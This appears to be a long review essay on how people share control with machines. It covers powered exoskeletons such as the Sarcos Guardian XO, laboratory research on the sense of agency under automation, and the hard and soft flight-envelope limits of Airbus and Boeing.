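The command u blends a command from the person with one from the machine. The person's share, a, ranges from 0, where the machine has full control, to 1, where the person does. This model does not fit the Guardian XO, because its controller does not independently plan where the arm should go and therefore issues no separate command to blend.

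But an out-of-date reading can act much like a second command. If a is 0.6 and the wearer stops while the machine is still issuing a command of half a metre per second from a tenth of a second ago, the arm keeps moving at 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.2 metres per second, and drifts 2 cm before the machine's command updates. If the wearer instead tries to pull back at half a metre per second, the arm moves back at only 0.1. The wearer may well feel that the machine is resisting them, although both commands came from the wearer, a tenth of a second apart.

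The prototype could not keep itself upright, so the wearer had to balance it. The wearer did not have to carry its mass but did have to start and stop it with every step. As in Bainbridge's process plants, the person did the part of the job that the designers had not automated.

### Who should follow whom

*Who's Leading This Dance?* (Kirkwood, Otmar and Hansia, 2021) treats the fit between suit and wearer as a problem of nonverbal communication. *Synchrony* means that two partners' movements match in form, rhythm and timing, as when two people walking together fall into step. Engineers had mostly tried to achieve it by making the machine follow the person, but Kirkwood and colleagues wanted to know what the person contributes.

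Kirkwood and colleagues borrowed *interaction adaptation theory*, which Judee Burgoon and colleagues developed to explain how people adjust to each other in conversation. People enter an encounter with requirements, expectations and desires, which together form a baseline. They tend to match a partner who does better than the baseline and compensate for one who does worse, for example by withdrawing. A worker might require a suit that fits, expect it to help with the job and want it to be comfortable. The theory predicts that the worker will follow the suit's rhythm if it is better overall than they anticipated, and resist it if it pinches and lags.

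The paper's main distinction is between two kinds of synchrony. *Automatic synchrony* happens without reflection, as when a wearer crosses a warehouse thinking only about the shelf on the far side. *Strategic synchrony* is deliberate, as when a wearer starts to lift a heavy part, waits for the suit's arms to respond and only then straightens up. Automatic synchrony leaves more attention for the work, but Kirkwood, Otmar and Hansia suspect that it could make workers feel powerless. Strategic synchrony lets workers decide how to move with the suit but takes more concentration. Kirkwood and colleagues argue that wearers exercise agency only in strategic synchrony, and that workers use it more when their own goals and their coworkers' habits encourage it.

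The claim about agency confuses two situations. In the first, the suit follows so closely that the wearer may stop thinking about it, but the wearer still decides where every limb goes. In the second, the suit keeps in step by moving the wearer, who decides nothing. Kirkwood, Otmar and Hansia define automatic synchrony by the absence of reflection, which covers the first situation, but they also describe it as synchrony that occurs whatever the wearer desires, which fits only the second. People seldom think about their legs while walking, but they still control them. Kirkwood also co-wrote the structurational theory in the previous section, in which habitual competence is a large part of what makes someone an agent.

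Later evidence also suggests that attention and control are separate. Dufraisse, Atain Kouadio and colleagues, in *Embodiment of Occupational Exoskeletons as Developing a Sense of Ownership and Readiness-To-Hand*, found that with repeated use people's attention moves from the device to the task, and that they come to perceive the device as part of themselves. If the exoskeleton had come to feel like their own body, it would be strange to call their reduced attention to it a loss of agency.

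Kirkwood, Otmar and Hansia had no data, and they explain why it would be hard to collect. An observer cannot tell by watching which movements come from the wearer and which from the suit, because the two are strapped together. Researchers would need one set of sensors on the suit and another on the wearer's clothing underneath. They would also need to check whether wearers who feel in step with the suit are actually moving in step with it.

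Anyone investigating an accident would face the same problem. If a wearer drops a crate on a colleague's foot, the wearer may say that the suit jerked, while the manufacturer may say that the wearer made the sudden movement. Records from the load cells could help settle the dispute, but the manufacturer or the employer would probably hold them.

### Power between two partners

In *Exoskeletons and the Future of Work*, Kirkwood, Wilkenfeld and Dunbar (2022) examine power, which they define as the ability to influence what others do. They use *dyadic power theory*, an account of power between two partners that Dunbar had developed for close relationships. One of its propositions is about heterosexual couples in patriarchal cultures, so applying the theory to a warehouse robot extends it beyond its original subject.

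In this theory, people judge their power by comparing their authority and resources with their partner's. *Authority* depends on norms about who ought to be in control. *Resources* are anything that helps a partner meet their needs or reach their goals. A *control attempt* is an effort to change what the other does, for instance by arguing or interrupting, and a *counter-control attempt* is an effort to resist.

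Suppose a warehouse has one powered suit, and Ana is the only worker trained to use it. Her access to the suit is a resource. Colleagues start asking her what it can lift, which gives her informal authority. When she tells Ben to leave the heavy pallets for her, she is making a control attempt. If he moves them himself with a forklift, he is making a counter-control attempt.

Dyadic power theory had 13 propositions. Kirkwood and colleagues revised five of them to cover exoskeletons and added a fourteenth. The table lists these six and one important proposition that they did not change. "Relative" means compared with the partner.

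| Proposition | Original version | Version for exoskeletons |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | Relative authority rises with relative resources | Relative authority and access to resources each increase the other |
| P2 | More relative resources bring more relative power | The same, for humans or machines |
| P3 | More relative authority brings more relative power | The same, for humans or machines |
| P4 | Perceived power and control attempts have a curvilinear relationship | Unchanged |
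| P5 | More control attempts bring more control over outcomes | Between a human and a machine with very unequal power, the stronger side's control attempts are likely to succeed |
| P8 | Perceived relative power and satisfaction with the relationship have a curvilinear relationship | Perceived power imbalances between humans and machines reduce job satisfaction |
| P14 | None | Teams that can shift power between members become more effective |

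The new P1 is about early users like Ana. Kirkwood and colleagues expect them to help rearrange the warehouse for the suits, write the safety rules and train others, and so to gain resources and standing. They cite a 1990 study by Burkhardt and Brass in which early adopters of a new technology became more central and powerful in their organisation. P1 is the best-supported part of the extension, partly because it is still about power between people.

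P2 and P3 go further by attributing power to the machine. The Guardian XO needed about 125 sensors to move. Kirkwood and colleagues point out that an employer could use the same data to track how each worker moves and how fast. The sensors would then count as a resource of the suit. If the suit also told wearers when to lift, where to put things and how quickly to work, much as software manages ride-hailing drivers, it would gain authority. Under P5, its instructions would probably succeed. Kirkwood and colleagues acknowledge that no manufacturer had marketed an exoskeleton for surveillance, so this part of the theory describes a hypothetical machine.

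If it did exist, the power would arguably belong to the manager who read the data and set the pace. Kirkwood and colleagues partly accept this when they write that the suit would also be a resource for managers. But their theory is about pairs and has no obvious place for a third party. A worker who slows down when the suit prompts them to speed up may be resisting the suit, the supervisor or both, and the worker would care which of them could impose a penalty.

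According to P4, people most often try to control partners with roughly as much power as they have, because someone with far less power has little hope of success and someone with far more has little need to try. In Dunbar's studies of people, equal partners used the most dominant behaviour, such as interrupting and contradicting. More powerful partners used almost as much, and the weakest used the least, so dominant behaviour seems to increase with relative power until partners are equal and then decrease slightly. Kirkwood and colleagues infer that two suit wearers would argue about how to use the suits, while a colleague without one would be less likely to interfere.

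The revision of P8 is more problematic. In the original, people are least satisfied with a relationship when they have either very little or very great power in it. Kirkwood and colleagues replace this with a simple negative effect of power imbalance, because they argue that large differences in power are normal at work. Their evidence is about people who lack power, such as hospital nurses who felt less respected and more stressed in junior positions. But the new wording covers any imbalance, including one in the wearer's favour. Carpenters have complete power over their hammers, and this does not seem to make them unhappy. P8 would be more plausible if it said that workers are less satisfied when they feel that the machine has power over them.

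P14 comes from research on teams in which the lead passes to whoever knows most about the current problem. In an operating theatre, for example, an experienced nurse may have more influence than an inexperienced doctor. P14 is reasonable advice for a team with one exoskeleton, as it would be for a team with one skilled welder.

Kirkwood and colleagues also discuss who gets to wear a suit. A powered suit could open heavy work to people who are not strong enough for it now, and might reduce the standing of workers who took pride in their strength. It could also shut people out, because suits are expensive and fit a limited range of bodies. Kirkwood and colleagues found that Sarcos published no height or weight limits for the Guardian XO. Later trials did little to fill this gap, because the men who wore the prototype averaged 1.8 metres in height, with a standard deviation of only 3 or 4 cm.

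### Thirteen men in the suit

Wilkenfeld and colleagues interviewed these men. Eight were novices who came for five sessions of two and a half hours each, over two to three weeks. The other five, called experts in the study, were engineers who had been testing the suit for more than three months and came for one session. The men walked, stepped over an obstacle, lifted and carried loads, pushed a cart and tapped targets. After every session, an interviewer spent 30 to 40 minutes asking the men how it had gone, how they had managed the suit and how safe they had felt.

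The suit made the novices strong but clumsy. One felt like a "95-year-old man that has the power of Superman". They shuffled to turn round, kept their arms close to their bodies and worried about falling. Another novice, pushing on something with the suit's arm, could not feel whether he was still pushing and had to look. Several found that they moved worse when they thought about their movements and better when they relaxed and tried to walk normally.

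In 2020 Delta, an airline exploring the suit with Sarcos, announced that an employee could use it to lift 200 pounds repeatedly for up to eight hours "without strain or fatigue". Yet one novice in the study said after his third session that the suit exhausted his back and made his feet sore, and another said after his fifth that it hurt his body. They wore an early prototype, so their complaints do not refute Delta's claim about the later product, but they do suggest that the prototype needed much improvement to meet it.

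The men disagreed about whether the wearer should adapt to the suit or the suit to the wearer. Some thought the wearer should learn what the suit required. After his first session, one novice blamed his own clumsiness, since he was not yet used to the posture and mass of the machine. Others thought the suit should follow them and blamed it when it did not. Another novice, also after his first session, felt that something had "pulled or shoved" him in a direction he had not caused. Among the engineers, one recommended anticipating the suit and fighting it, but another warned that wearers who fight the suit fall further out of step with it, and that the controller then responds less.

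Wilkenfeld and colleagues present this mainly as a division between participants, though they note that a few changed their minds between sessions. Their quotations suggest that one person could also be on both sides at once. After his fifth session, one novice was sure that the suit would follow his hand "because that's how it's built". In the same interview he described walking as something the suit would take care of, and admitted that he still had trouble pulling it forward from the waist. He may have been leading the suit with his arms and following it with his legs. Kirkwood, Otmar and Hansia had suggested that some parts of a suit might fall into step more automatically than others, and this would be likely in this prototype, which had no motors at the ankles.

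Many of the men talked about the suit as if it were alive. They said it got tired and had likes and dislikes, and one man regretted that the tasks had left him no time to bond with it. Kirkwood and colleagues had heard similar remarks in an unpublished pilot test and took them as preliminary evidence that people attribute some agency to these machines. The two papers are not independent, however, because the remark about being pulled or shoved appears in both.

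Such talk also does not establish what the speakers believed. Sailors talk about what a boat likes without thinking that it has preferences. The men who spoke this way about the suit also compared it to a hiking backpack, a motorcycle and a forklift. Wilkenfeld and colleagues leave open whether people who think of the suit as a partner feel less in control than people who think of it as a tool. Finding out would take an experiment.

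The study used a convenience sample of 13 people, all men, so it cannot show how common any of these experiences is. The researchers pooled the novices' sessions with the engineers', so they could not say how much practice helps. Three of the six authors had also been on the team that designed the suit, but the paper reports many complaints about it, so any bias in its favor was probably small.

### Can a suit take part in a power struggle?

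Kirkwood and colleagues call their paper conceptual and ask others to test its ideas, though the interviews offer some illustrations. Dyadic power theory includes *latent power*, where the weaker partner works out what the stronger one wants and goes along with it to avoid conflict. A wearer who learns which movements work in the suit, and shuffles accordingly, appears to be doing this. But people who learn to ride a motorcycle also adjust to the machine, and the theory does little to explain how.

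One objection to applying the theory to exoskeletons is that it is about perceived power, and a suit perceives nothing. A suit cannot judge whether it is stronger or weaker than the wearer, or report whether it is satisfied with the relationship. Kirkwood and colleagues accept that exoskeletons have no artificial intelligence, but see nothing in the theory that confines it to humans. They can reply that a person's behaviour depends on the person's own perceptions. Wearers who feel that the suit has power over them may give in or resist, even if the suit perceives nothing.

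That reply works for propositions about what wearers do and feel, but less well for propositions about what the suit does, because a control attempt must have an aim. The suit that dragged a wearer's arm 5 cm too far did so because of a delay, not to move the arm to a particular place. If that delay counts as a control attempt, so does the pull of a heavy door with a stiff spring. A suit that set the pace of work would be different, since somebody would have chosen the pace to change what the wearer did.

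The theory could still prove useful by predicting something that mechanics does not. Researchers could use a suit that plans some movements itself, so that the blending formula applies, and vary the machine's share of control from none to nearly all. The load cells would record how hard the wearer pushed back. If P4 and the related propositions on counter-control extend to machines, wearers should resist most when they and the machine seem about equally powerful, and less when the machine is clearly in charge. If only mechanics matters, resistance should keep growing with the machine's share, because the wearer has more to push against. Resistance that peaked near equal power would be good evidence that the propositions extend to machines, though researchers would have to rule out exhaustion as the reason it then fell.

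Later studies have measured other things. Dufraisse and colleagues studied *embodiment*, the degree to which a device comes to feel like part of the body. *Occupational Exoskeletons as Symbionts* draws on an account of people and machines as symbionts, organisms that live in close association. This account divides the human experience into four parts: embodiment, absorption in the task, sense of agency and acceptance. It is easier to apply to exoskeletons than a theory of couples because it does not require the suit to want or perceive anything. It is less useful for studying employers and surveillance, the subjects on which Kirkwood and colleagues are most useful.

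### Four ways of sharing a body

*Investigating Workers' Attitude toward Exoskeletons* (Gauttier, Lugova and Reineke, 2025) is the study that comes closest to testing how control feels at work. The researchers filmed workers doing tasks with and without exoskeletons, then had each worker complete two *Q-sorts*, in which a person arranges a set of statements by how well each fits their own experience. Researchers then look for people who arranged the statements similarly, so they can identify shared points of view without asking everyone for a score on the same scale.

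Gauttier and colleagues describe the results in terms of the sense of agency, which psychologists also measure in the laboratory, and *body ownership*, the feeling that a body or a part of it is one's own. Each feeling can be high or low, and the researchers found all four combinations to various degrees.

| | High body ownership | Low body ownership |
|---|---|---|
| **High sense of agency** | Super body | Tele-body |
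| **Low sense of agency** | Possessed body | Chauffeured body |

With a super body, the worker feels stronger and the strength feels like their own. With a tele-body, the worker is in control but seems to be operating something separate, rather like the operator of the underwater arm. With a possessed body, the limbs feel like the worker's own but something else seems to be moving them. With a chauffeured body, the worker has no sense of owning the limbs or controlling them, and is more or less carried along.

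Gauttier and colleagues found that workers experienced a chauffeured body because they had difficulty regaining control of their movements. This suggests that the feeling of control depends partly on being able to take it back. Wearers can take back control many times a minute, whenever they stop, turn or change their mind, and even small delays could add up and make them feel like passengers. Gauttier and colleagues recommend controllers that adapt to the individual and make clear what they are doing. An engineer in the study by Wilkenfeld and colleagues had similarly asked for more feedback on what the suit was doing at each moment.

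Workers with a super body tended to have a positive, accepting attitude to exoskeletons. This fits badly with P8 as Kirkwood and colleagues worded it, if feeling fully in control of a powerful machine counts as an imbalance, but it fits the narrower version well, in which workers mind only when the machine seems to control them. Gauttier and colleagues did not test either version directly, because they measured attitudes to exoskeletons, not job satisfaction. A Q-sort also cannot show whether feeling in control made workers like the device, or whether workers who already liked it were more inclined to feel in control.

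Acceptance does not guarantee safety, and Gauttier and colleagues warn that the super body raises long-term ethical issues. For example, a worker who feels that the suit's strength is their own might agree to lift loads they would refuse if they thought about what would happen when the battery ran out.

### What became of the Guardian XO

Guterl (2019), in *XO-rbitant Strength*, reported that Sarcos expected to release a commercial version of the suit in early 2020, but it was still in development in February 2023. Sarcos' *Current Report* (2023), a filing to American regulators, announced that three of its other robots were for sale and added only that work on the exoskeleton was continuing. That November the company suspended development of its hardware products to concentrate on AI software for other manufacturers' robots. In its annual report for 2023, *Form 10-K*, Sarcos admitted that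 it had failed to commercialise the hardware it had worked on for decades. The repair site iFixit lists 2024 as the year the suit was discontinued and $100,000 a year as its rental price.

The company now calls itself Palladyne AI. According to TechBuzz News (2026), its leaders had concluded that the market for wearable robots was narrow and needed too much capital. In October 2026 the product menu on Palladyne AI's *Palladyne™ IQ* page listed AI software, drones and loitering munitions, but no exoskeleton. So the machine that Kirkwood and colleagues had in mind has not led to the workplace they imagined, where a few workers wear scarce and very powerful suits.

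Lighter exoskeletons have done better. In *This Hiking Exoskeleton May Actually Help Your Bad Knees, Finally*, Barr (2026) reports that the IFA electronics fair in Berlin was full of them that September, most from Chinese brands. Barr tried one, the Hypershell Halo, which sits on the hips and straps to the thighs and calves. Its sensors detect a step and its motors help the leg through it. In *Exoskeleton maker Edgerun close to sales to Ukraine and US, CEO says*, Ruitenberg (2026) describes a walking aid for soldiers that also sits on the hips and pushes the wearer forward, which the company compares to an electric bicycle.

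A device of this kind gives its wearer a push at the right moment in each stride, and a badly timed push is presumably more of a nuisance than a danger. Kirkwood and colleagues' worry about surveillance still applies, because even a small exoskeleton has to sense how its wearer moves, and an employer who supplied one might want to see the data.

Workers have some say in whether exoskeletons stay in use. *Adopting occupational exoskeletons* (Wioland, 2025), a review of research at INRS, a French occupational safety institute, reports that people broadly agree on the benefits of exoskeletons but that workplaces have not adopted them systematically. Poor interaction between the device and its wearer can cause stress, injury and accidents. Workers weigh an exoskeleton's advantages against its drawbacks before they try it, while they are getting used to it and once it has become routine, and they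 decide whether to continue. A worker who decides against it can take it off, as long as the employer allows that.

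## Experiments on whether people feel in control

A wearer who complains that an exoskeleton shoved them is reporting a feeling, which might not match the forces measured by the load cells. Psychologists study the feeling of control, called the sense of agency, in the laboratory, where they know exactly what the person and the machine each did. *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions*, a 2014 review, explains why designers should care about it, above all when a person supervises a partly automated system and has to answer for its failures. Someone who does not feel that they are causing a machine's actions may be less willing to accept responsibility for them.

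### Ratings and intentional binding

The simplest method is to ask participants after a task to rate how much control they felt, or how much they caused the result. These ratings are easy to collect, but participants already know the outcome when they give them, and they may report what they think they should have felt.

The other main method does not mention control at all. In 2002 Patrick Haggard and colleagues reported that when people press a key and something happens shortly afterwards, they judge the two events to be closer together in time than they really were. When the movement is involuntary, the interval seems longer instead. Haggard called the effect *intentional binding*, and the calculation is a subtraction:

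binding = actual interval − judged interval

If a tone sounds 700 milliseconds after a key press and the participant judges the gap to be 600, binding is 100 milliseconds. People misjudge short intervals for many reasons, so researchers need a baseline. If the same person judges the gap between two computer-generated tones to be 720 milliseconds when it is actually 700, the baseline is −20, and pressing the key has made a difference of 120 milliseconds.

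Many psychologists think that binding and ratings measure different things. Binding is supposed to measure the *feeling of agency*, a background experience that people hardly notice until an action goes wrong. Ratings are supposed to measure the *judgement of agency*, the conclusion people reach when they stop to consider whether they caused something.

### The comparator account

The best-known explanation of the feeling of control is the *comparator account*. When a person acts, the brain predicts the result and compares the prediction with what the person senses. The person feels that they caused the result if the two match, and the feeling weakens if they don't. A driver who turns the wheel left expects the car to go left, and thinks about control only if it doesn't.

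*The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (Collier, Narayan and Admoni, 2025) measures the mismatch as the angle between the direction a person asks for and the direction a robot arm takes. The 24 participants used a joystick to steer the arm towards objects on a table, while a computer blended its own choice of direction with theirs, much as in the blending formula for exoskeletons. If the person pushes right while the computer aims straight ahead at the same speed, and the computer's share is a quarter, the arm moves 18 degrees away from the requested direction. The angle is 45 degrees when the share is a half and 72 degrees when it is three quarters. If both aim right, the angle is zero whatever the share. Ratings of agency tended to be low when the average angle was large, as the comparator account predicts.

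Prediction cannot be the whole explanation, however. In a 2004 experiment by Daniel Wegner and colleagues, participants wore a smock and kept their arms at their sides while an experimenter behind them reached through the sleeves. Participants reported some control over the experimenter's arms, particularly when they heard each movement announced in advance. They had sent no command to those arms, so they presumably inferred control because the movements they saw matched what they had in mind. According to a compromise theory called *cue integration*, the brain uses both its own predictions and outside evidence, such as whether the task is going well, and gives more weight to whichever seems more reliable.

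### Does automation weaken the feeling?

Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, were the first to study this with something like a real machine. Thirteen people from a French aerospace laboratory, with no particular expertise in flying, supervised a simulated aircraft on a set route. Occasionally another aircraft appeared in the way, and the computer always detected it. At the lowest level of automation, the participant chose a new heading, entered it with a scroll wheel and pressed a button to engage it. At the second level the computer chose the heading, and at the third it also entered it. At the fourth the computer also engaged the heading, and the participant only watched.

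A message 750, 1,500 or 2,250 milliseconds after the button press then reported whether the conflict was resolved. Participants estimated the delay on a scale from zero to three seconds. They did this nine times at each level, and then rated how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre.

With each step up in automation, the delay seemed longer and the ratings fell. The researchers calculated the correlation between judged delay and rating for each participant, and the average was −0.84. This is weaker evidence of a link than it seems, because each correlation rests on only four points, one per level of automation, and any two measures that change steadily over four levels will correlate strongly. Automation also had no significant effect on the judged delay when the real delay was 750 milliseconds, though binding experiments often use intervals that short.

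The first three levels all ended with the same button press and the same message, yet the delay seemed longer when the computer had chosen or entered the heading. Comparing the predicted message with the actual one would not obviously produce that difference. Berberian and colleagues concluded that choosing and planning an action also contribute to the sense of having caused its result.

Collier and colleagues found a similar decline with their robot arm. As the computer's share of control rose from none to all, people's ratings of how in control they felt fell on all four questions, while the arm took a shorter path to the object.

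*Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* (Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada, 2021) found almost the opposite in two experiments with 30 adults each. Participants used a joystick to keep a cursor at the centre of a bar that moved unpredictably and changed width. They weren't told that the computer was removing part of their error. At 33% automation, for example, a cursor that should have been 90 pixels off centre appeared only 60 off. Participants felt more in control with this help than without it. When the computer removed 90% of the error, their ratings were about the same as with no help, and they fell below that level only at 95% and above.

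When a computer helps people without their knowledge, the secrecy explains some of the increase in how much control they feel, but probably not all of it. Ueda and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people felt more in control of a dot when a computer ignored any key press that would have moved it away from its goal. Another team repeated the experiment after telling participants about the help and found the same increase.

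The difference probably lies in what the automation took over. In the aircraft task it took decisions away from people, whereas in the tracking task people kept moving the joystick throughout and the computer brought the cursor closer to where they were trying to put it. Collier's robot also headed for the right object, but it got there by visibly departing from the direction its user had asked for. The percentage of a task that is automated is therefore a poor guide to how much control users will feel they have.

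### Feeling in control and having control

Whether a person has control depends on what would happen if they acted differently. At 90% automation in the tracking task, the computer removed nine tenths of any deviation from centre, whether mistaken or deliberate, so a participant who let the cursor drift 200 pixels off centre would have seen it only 20 pixels off. Participants still felt about as much control as when the computer left their steering unchanged. At full automation, the joystick had no effect on the cursor's position, yet participants did not rate their control significantly lower than when they were steering and the computer was enlarging their errors by 66%.

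People can also feel less in control even when they have control. In *Attribution of intentional agency towards robots reduces one's own sense of agency*, Ciardo, Beyer and colleagues (2020) had 30 participants play a game in which a balloon inflated towards a pin. Participants could stop the balloon by tapping a cube. They lost fewer points the longer they waited, but lost the most if the balloon burst. They played some rounds alone and others opposite Cozmo, a small toy robot that could stop the balloon with its own cube, in which case the participant lost no points. After each round, participants rated, from 1 to 8, how much control they had over the number of points lost.

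The researchers looked at the rounds in which the participant had stopped the balloon and the robot had done nothing. The average rating was 6.50 when participants played alone and 6.23 when the robot could have acted, even though they lost slightly fewer points with the robot there. In a third experiment, which analysed data from 26 people, the ratings were 6.58 alone and 6.28 with a partner, and did not differ significantly between Cozmo and a human partner. Ciardo and colleagues favour the explanation that people automatically think about what a partner might do, which interferes with planning their own action.

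In their second experiment, 30 other people played with a faulty air pump that sometimes stopped inflating the balloon. The pump affected the game much as the robot did but would not appear to have intentions. Ratings were 5.82 with a working pump and 5.72 with the faulty one, which is not a significant difference. Ciardo and colleagues infer that the robot weakened the feeling of control because people saw it as having intentions.

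That inference needs more support. Felt control fell by only 0.27 points on an eight-point scale with the robot, and it also fell with the pump, by 0.10. To show that the robot had a larger effect, the researchers would need to compare the two drops directly, and they do not report doing so. In the third experiment, participants' ratings of how lifelike and intelligent the robot seemed did not predict how much control they felt. The finding that a potential partner slightly reduces felt control has better support, since it appeared in two of the experiments and in earlier work with human partners.

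The robot arm is another case in which people had control but barely felt it. Even when the computer chose the direction entirely, the arm moved only while the user was pushing the joystick. Participants could have stopped it at any moment by letting go, but they gave this setting low ratings. Asking participants whether a machine moved as they wanted may not capture the value of being able to stop it.

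How much control people feel can differ from how much they have, because they cannot directly perceive their influence. They rely on signs that usually accompany it, such as success, good timing and a match between the result and what they intended. A designer can provide those signs without giving people any influence, or remove the signs without reducing the influence people have.

*Meaningful human control* is the requirement that a system respond to human reasons and that some person understand it and answer for it. In the master's thesis *Empirical Foundations for Meaningful Human Control*, Tiebosch (2024) argues that evidence on helpful machines supports the first part of this requirement, because people keep their sense of agency when a machine serves their broader aims, even if it overrides what they are doing at that moment. But the participants Ueda and colleagues tested kept that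 sense without knowing that the computer was helping them, so it is no evidence that anyone understands the machine.

### Shared steering and AI assistants

Recent experiments have tested machines more like the ones people use. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) put 24 drivers in a simulator with two kinds of automated steering. In one, the driver and the computer both turned the wheel all the time, and the driver could feel the computer's force through it. In the other, the computer steered until the driver pushed hard enough on the wheel to take over completely. At some point in every automated drive, the computer steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, and the driver had to prevent a crash.

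Drivers reacted sooner when they shared the steering with the car, and tended to report more control. But after the researchers allowed for the type of steering, slower reactions went with higher ratings of control, the reverse of what they had expected. They suggest that a late reaction requires a larger correction, which may feel more like taking action. The result could also be due to chance, since they tested 15 relationships between behaviour and feelings and confirmed only one of their predictions. Either way, the ratings would have been a poor guide to which drivers were ready to step in.

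Drivers felt the car understood them better when they and the computer pushed against each other less, which was the one prediction that held up. The car was only following a path that the researchers had recorded beforehand, and it never adapted to the driver.

*Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (Didion, Garaialde and Coyle, 2026) used a simple online game to study how people experience telling a machine what to do, as opposed to steering it. Participants pressed a key, a synthetic voice said "left" or "right", and a character then moved that way to win or lose points. The arrow keys let participants choose the direction, while the space bar made the computer choose at random. In the results from 47 people, the gap between the key press and the voice seemed shorter than it was, but the gap between the voice and the movement did not. Yet when participants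 had chosen the direction, they mostly judged that they had caused the movement.

Didion and colleagues conclude that people who give instructions do not instinctively feel that the outcome is theirs, and that designers should make them pause and think about their responsibility. The evidence that this feeling is missing is weaker than the evidence for the judgement. Participants never estimated the whole gap from their own key press to the movement. The researchers also analysed what remained of each error after removing the effect of interval length. These remainders normally average about zero over a whole experiment, so if one gap comes out short, another must come out long. The difference between the two gaps is therefore better supported than the claim that one showed binding and the other showed none, although the raw errors in an earlier experiment of theirs gave a similar pattern.

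With AI systems that write or draw, people can feel in control of the work without feeling that they made it. In *Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates* (2026), eight people tried a creative tool and gave average ratings of 3.89 for control over the process but 2.75 for authorship. One felt steered by the AI's multiple-choice options. Many of the writers in *From Use to Oversight* (2026) felt highly in control of an AI writing assistant, partly because they still had to do much of the writing. These are small studies of people's impressions, but they suggest that asking users of such tools only about control would miss their sense of authorship, which they also care about.

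### Does binding measure agency or causality?

Critics of intentional binding think it has the wrong name. In 2012 the psychologist Marc Buehner found that a mechanical cause could also make an interval seem shorter, and argued that binding comes from seeing one event as the cause of another. If he is right, a short judged interval shows that a person thinks the key press caused the tone, but not necessarily that they feel in control. The aircraft experiment would then need a different interpretation. *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* still treats binding as a measure of agency, but describes the experiment's result as a weaker perception of the link between cause and effect.

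Some experiments with robots seem to favour the critics. Pascolini, Bayliss and colleagues, in *Observed non-humanoid robot actions induce vicarious agency when perceived as social actors*, had about 30 students hold down a key to reproduce the interval between an event and a tone. The event was a key press by the student, the experimenter or a Cozmo robot, or another tone. Intervals seemed shortest after the students' own presses, then after the experimenter's, then after the robot's, and longest after a tone. The students had no control over the robot, so the binding after its presses cannot reflect their own control.

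Defenders reply that people can have a *vicarious* sense of agency, following someone else's action as if it were their own. In a second experiment, Pascolini and colleagues found weaker binding in people who had handled the robot as a mechanism than in people who had played a social game with it. *Human-likeness and attribution of intentionality predict vicarious sense of agency* (Roselli, Ciardo and colleagues, 2022) reports binding for a humanoid robot's actions, and stronger binding in people who were inclined to credit robots with intentions. The robot's key press causes the tone equally in all these cases, so causality alone should not produce the difference. A critic could answer that people who see a robot as having intentions are also more likely to see it as a genuine cause.

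The game with the left and right commands offers a more direct test, though Didion and colleagues did not design it as one. Both kinds of key press made the computer speak, but participants who pressed an arrow key decided what it would say, while those who pressed the space bar only triggered a random choice. Binding was about the same in the two conditions, but ratings differed sharply. One would expect this if binding depends on whether a person set something off, regardless of how much say they had in it.

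A purely causal account still does not easily explain the aircraft experiment, in which the same button press produced different amounts of binding depending on who had chosen the heading. But participants who had just chosen a heading had also been busier, and George and colleagues mention extra mental load as a possible cause of binding. Until an experiment separates workload from choice, binding is best treated as evidence about perceived causes, which intentions may strengthen. Researchers still have to ask operators whether they feel in control, and test what happens when operators intervene to find out whether they are in control.

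### From the laboratory to a working day

In these experiments, the same person does the same task under several arrangements, usually in random or balanced order, so a difference in ratings probably comes from the arrangement. They establish that a design change can alter how much control people feel without changing their actual influence.

These experiments are much less informative about a job. The tracking experiment took about 20 minutes, and the drivers in the simulator spent about 14 minutes on the recorded drives. Sessions this short cannot reveal the gradual loss of attention and skill that worried Bainbridge. The drivers also met a failure in every automated drive, after a warning that the system might be unsafe, whereas a supervisor at work may go a year without seeing one. None of the participants were working pilots or plant operators, and most of them risked nothing worse than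 losing points.

Binding is also limited to gaps of a few seconds at most. A dispatcher whose decision takes effect hours later cannot usefully estimate the delay in milliseconds, so researchers studying slow systems have to rely on ratings and behaviour.

Collier and colleagues describe a longer study, in which people with spinal cord injuries used an assistive robot arm for three weeks, either steering it by hand or letting it work by itself. The automatic arm took much less effort, but at the end those who steered by hand were more satisfied on average. The study measured satisfaction, not the sense of agency, so it is unclear whether they liked steering because it made them feel in control. But they had used the arm long enough for the novelty to wear off, unlike the men who tried the Guardian XO for a few sessions.

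## Aircraft that can overrule the pilot

Aircraft manufacturers have disagreed since the 1980s about whether a flight computer should be able to refuse a pilot's command. In the experiments, people lost a few points at most when a computer stepped in at the wrong moment. In an aircraft, the same mistake can kill everyone on board, and so can having no computer to step in.

### Hard limits and soft limits

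Every aircraft has a *flight envelope*, the range of speeds, angles and loads within which it can fly safely. If the wing meets the air at too steep an angle, it stalls, losing much of its lift. If the pilot pulls up too hard at high speed, the structure may bend or break. In older airliners, keeping the aircraft inside the envelope was mostly the pilot's job. With *fly-by-wire*, computers read the pilot's control movements and send electrical signals to the control surfaces on the wings and tail, so they can reduce a command before passing it on. According to Airbus (2023), the company first used fly-by-wire to enforce all the critical limits on an airliner with the A320 in 1988.

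In normal operation, an Airbus has *hard limits*, which the pilot cannot override. Pulling the stick all the way back produces at most 2.5 g, at which everyone on board feels two and a half times their usual weight. Boeing chose *soft limits* for the 777, its first fly-by-wire airliner, and later for the 787. According to Airways, the pilot feels resistance and gets warnings near the edge of the flight envelope, but can override the limits in an emergency. FlightDeckFriend's *Boeing versus Airbus* quotes Boeing's stated principle that the pilot is "the final authority".

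Hard limits are based on the assumption that the pilot is the one most likely to make a mistake. FlightDeckFriend's *Airbus vs Boeing Differences in Design Philosophy* links them to the finding that human error causes most airline accidents. They also help pilots who aren't making a mistake, because a pilot who sees a mountain ahead can pull the stick fully back without judging how much load the wings can take. The case for soft limits is that designers make mistakes too, because they set the limits years earlier and cannot foresee every emergency.

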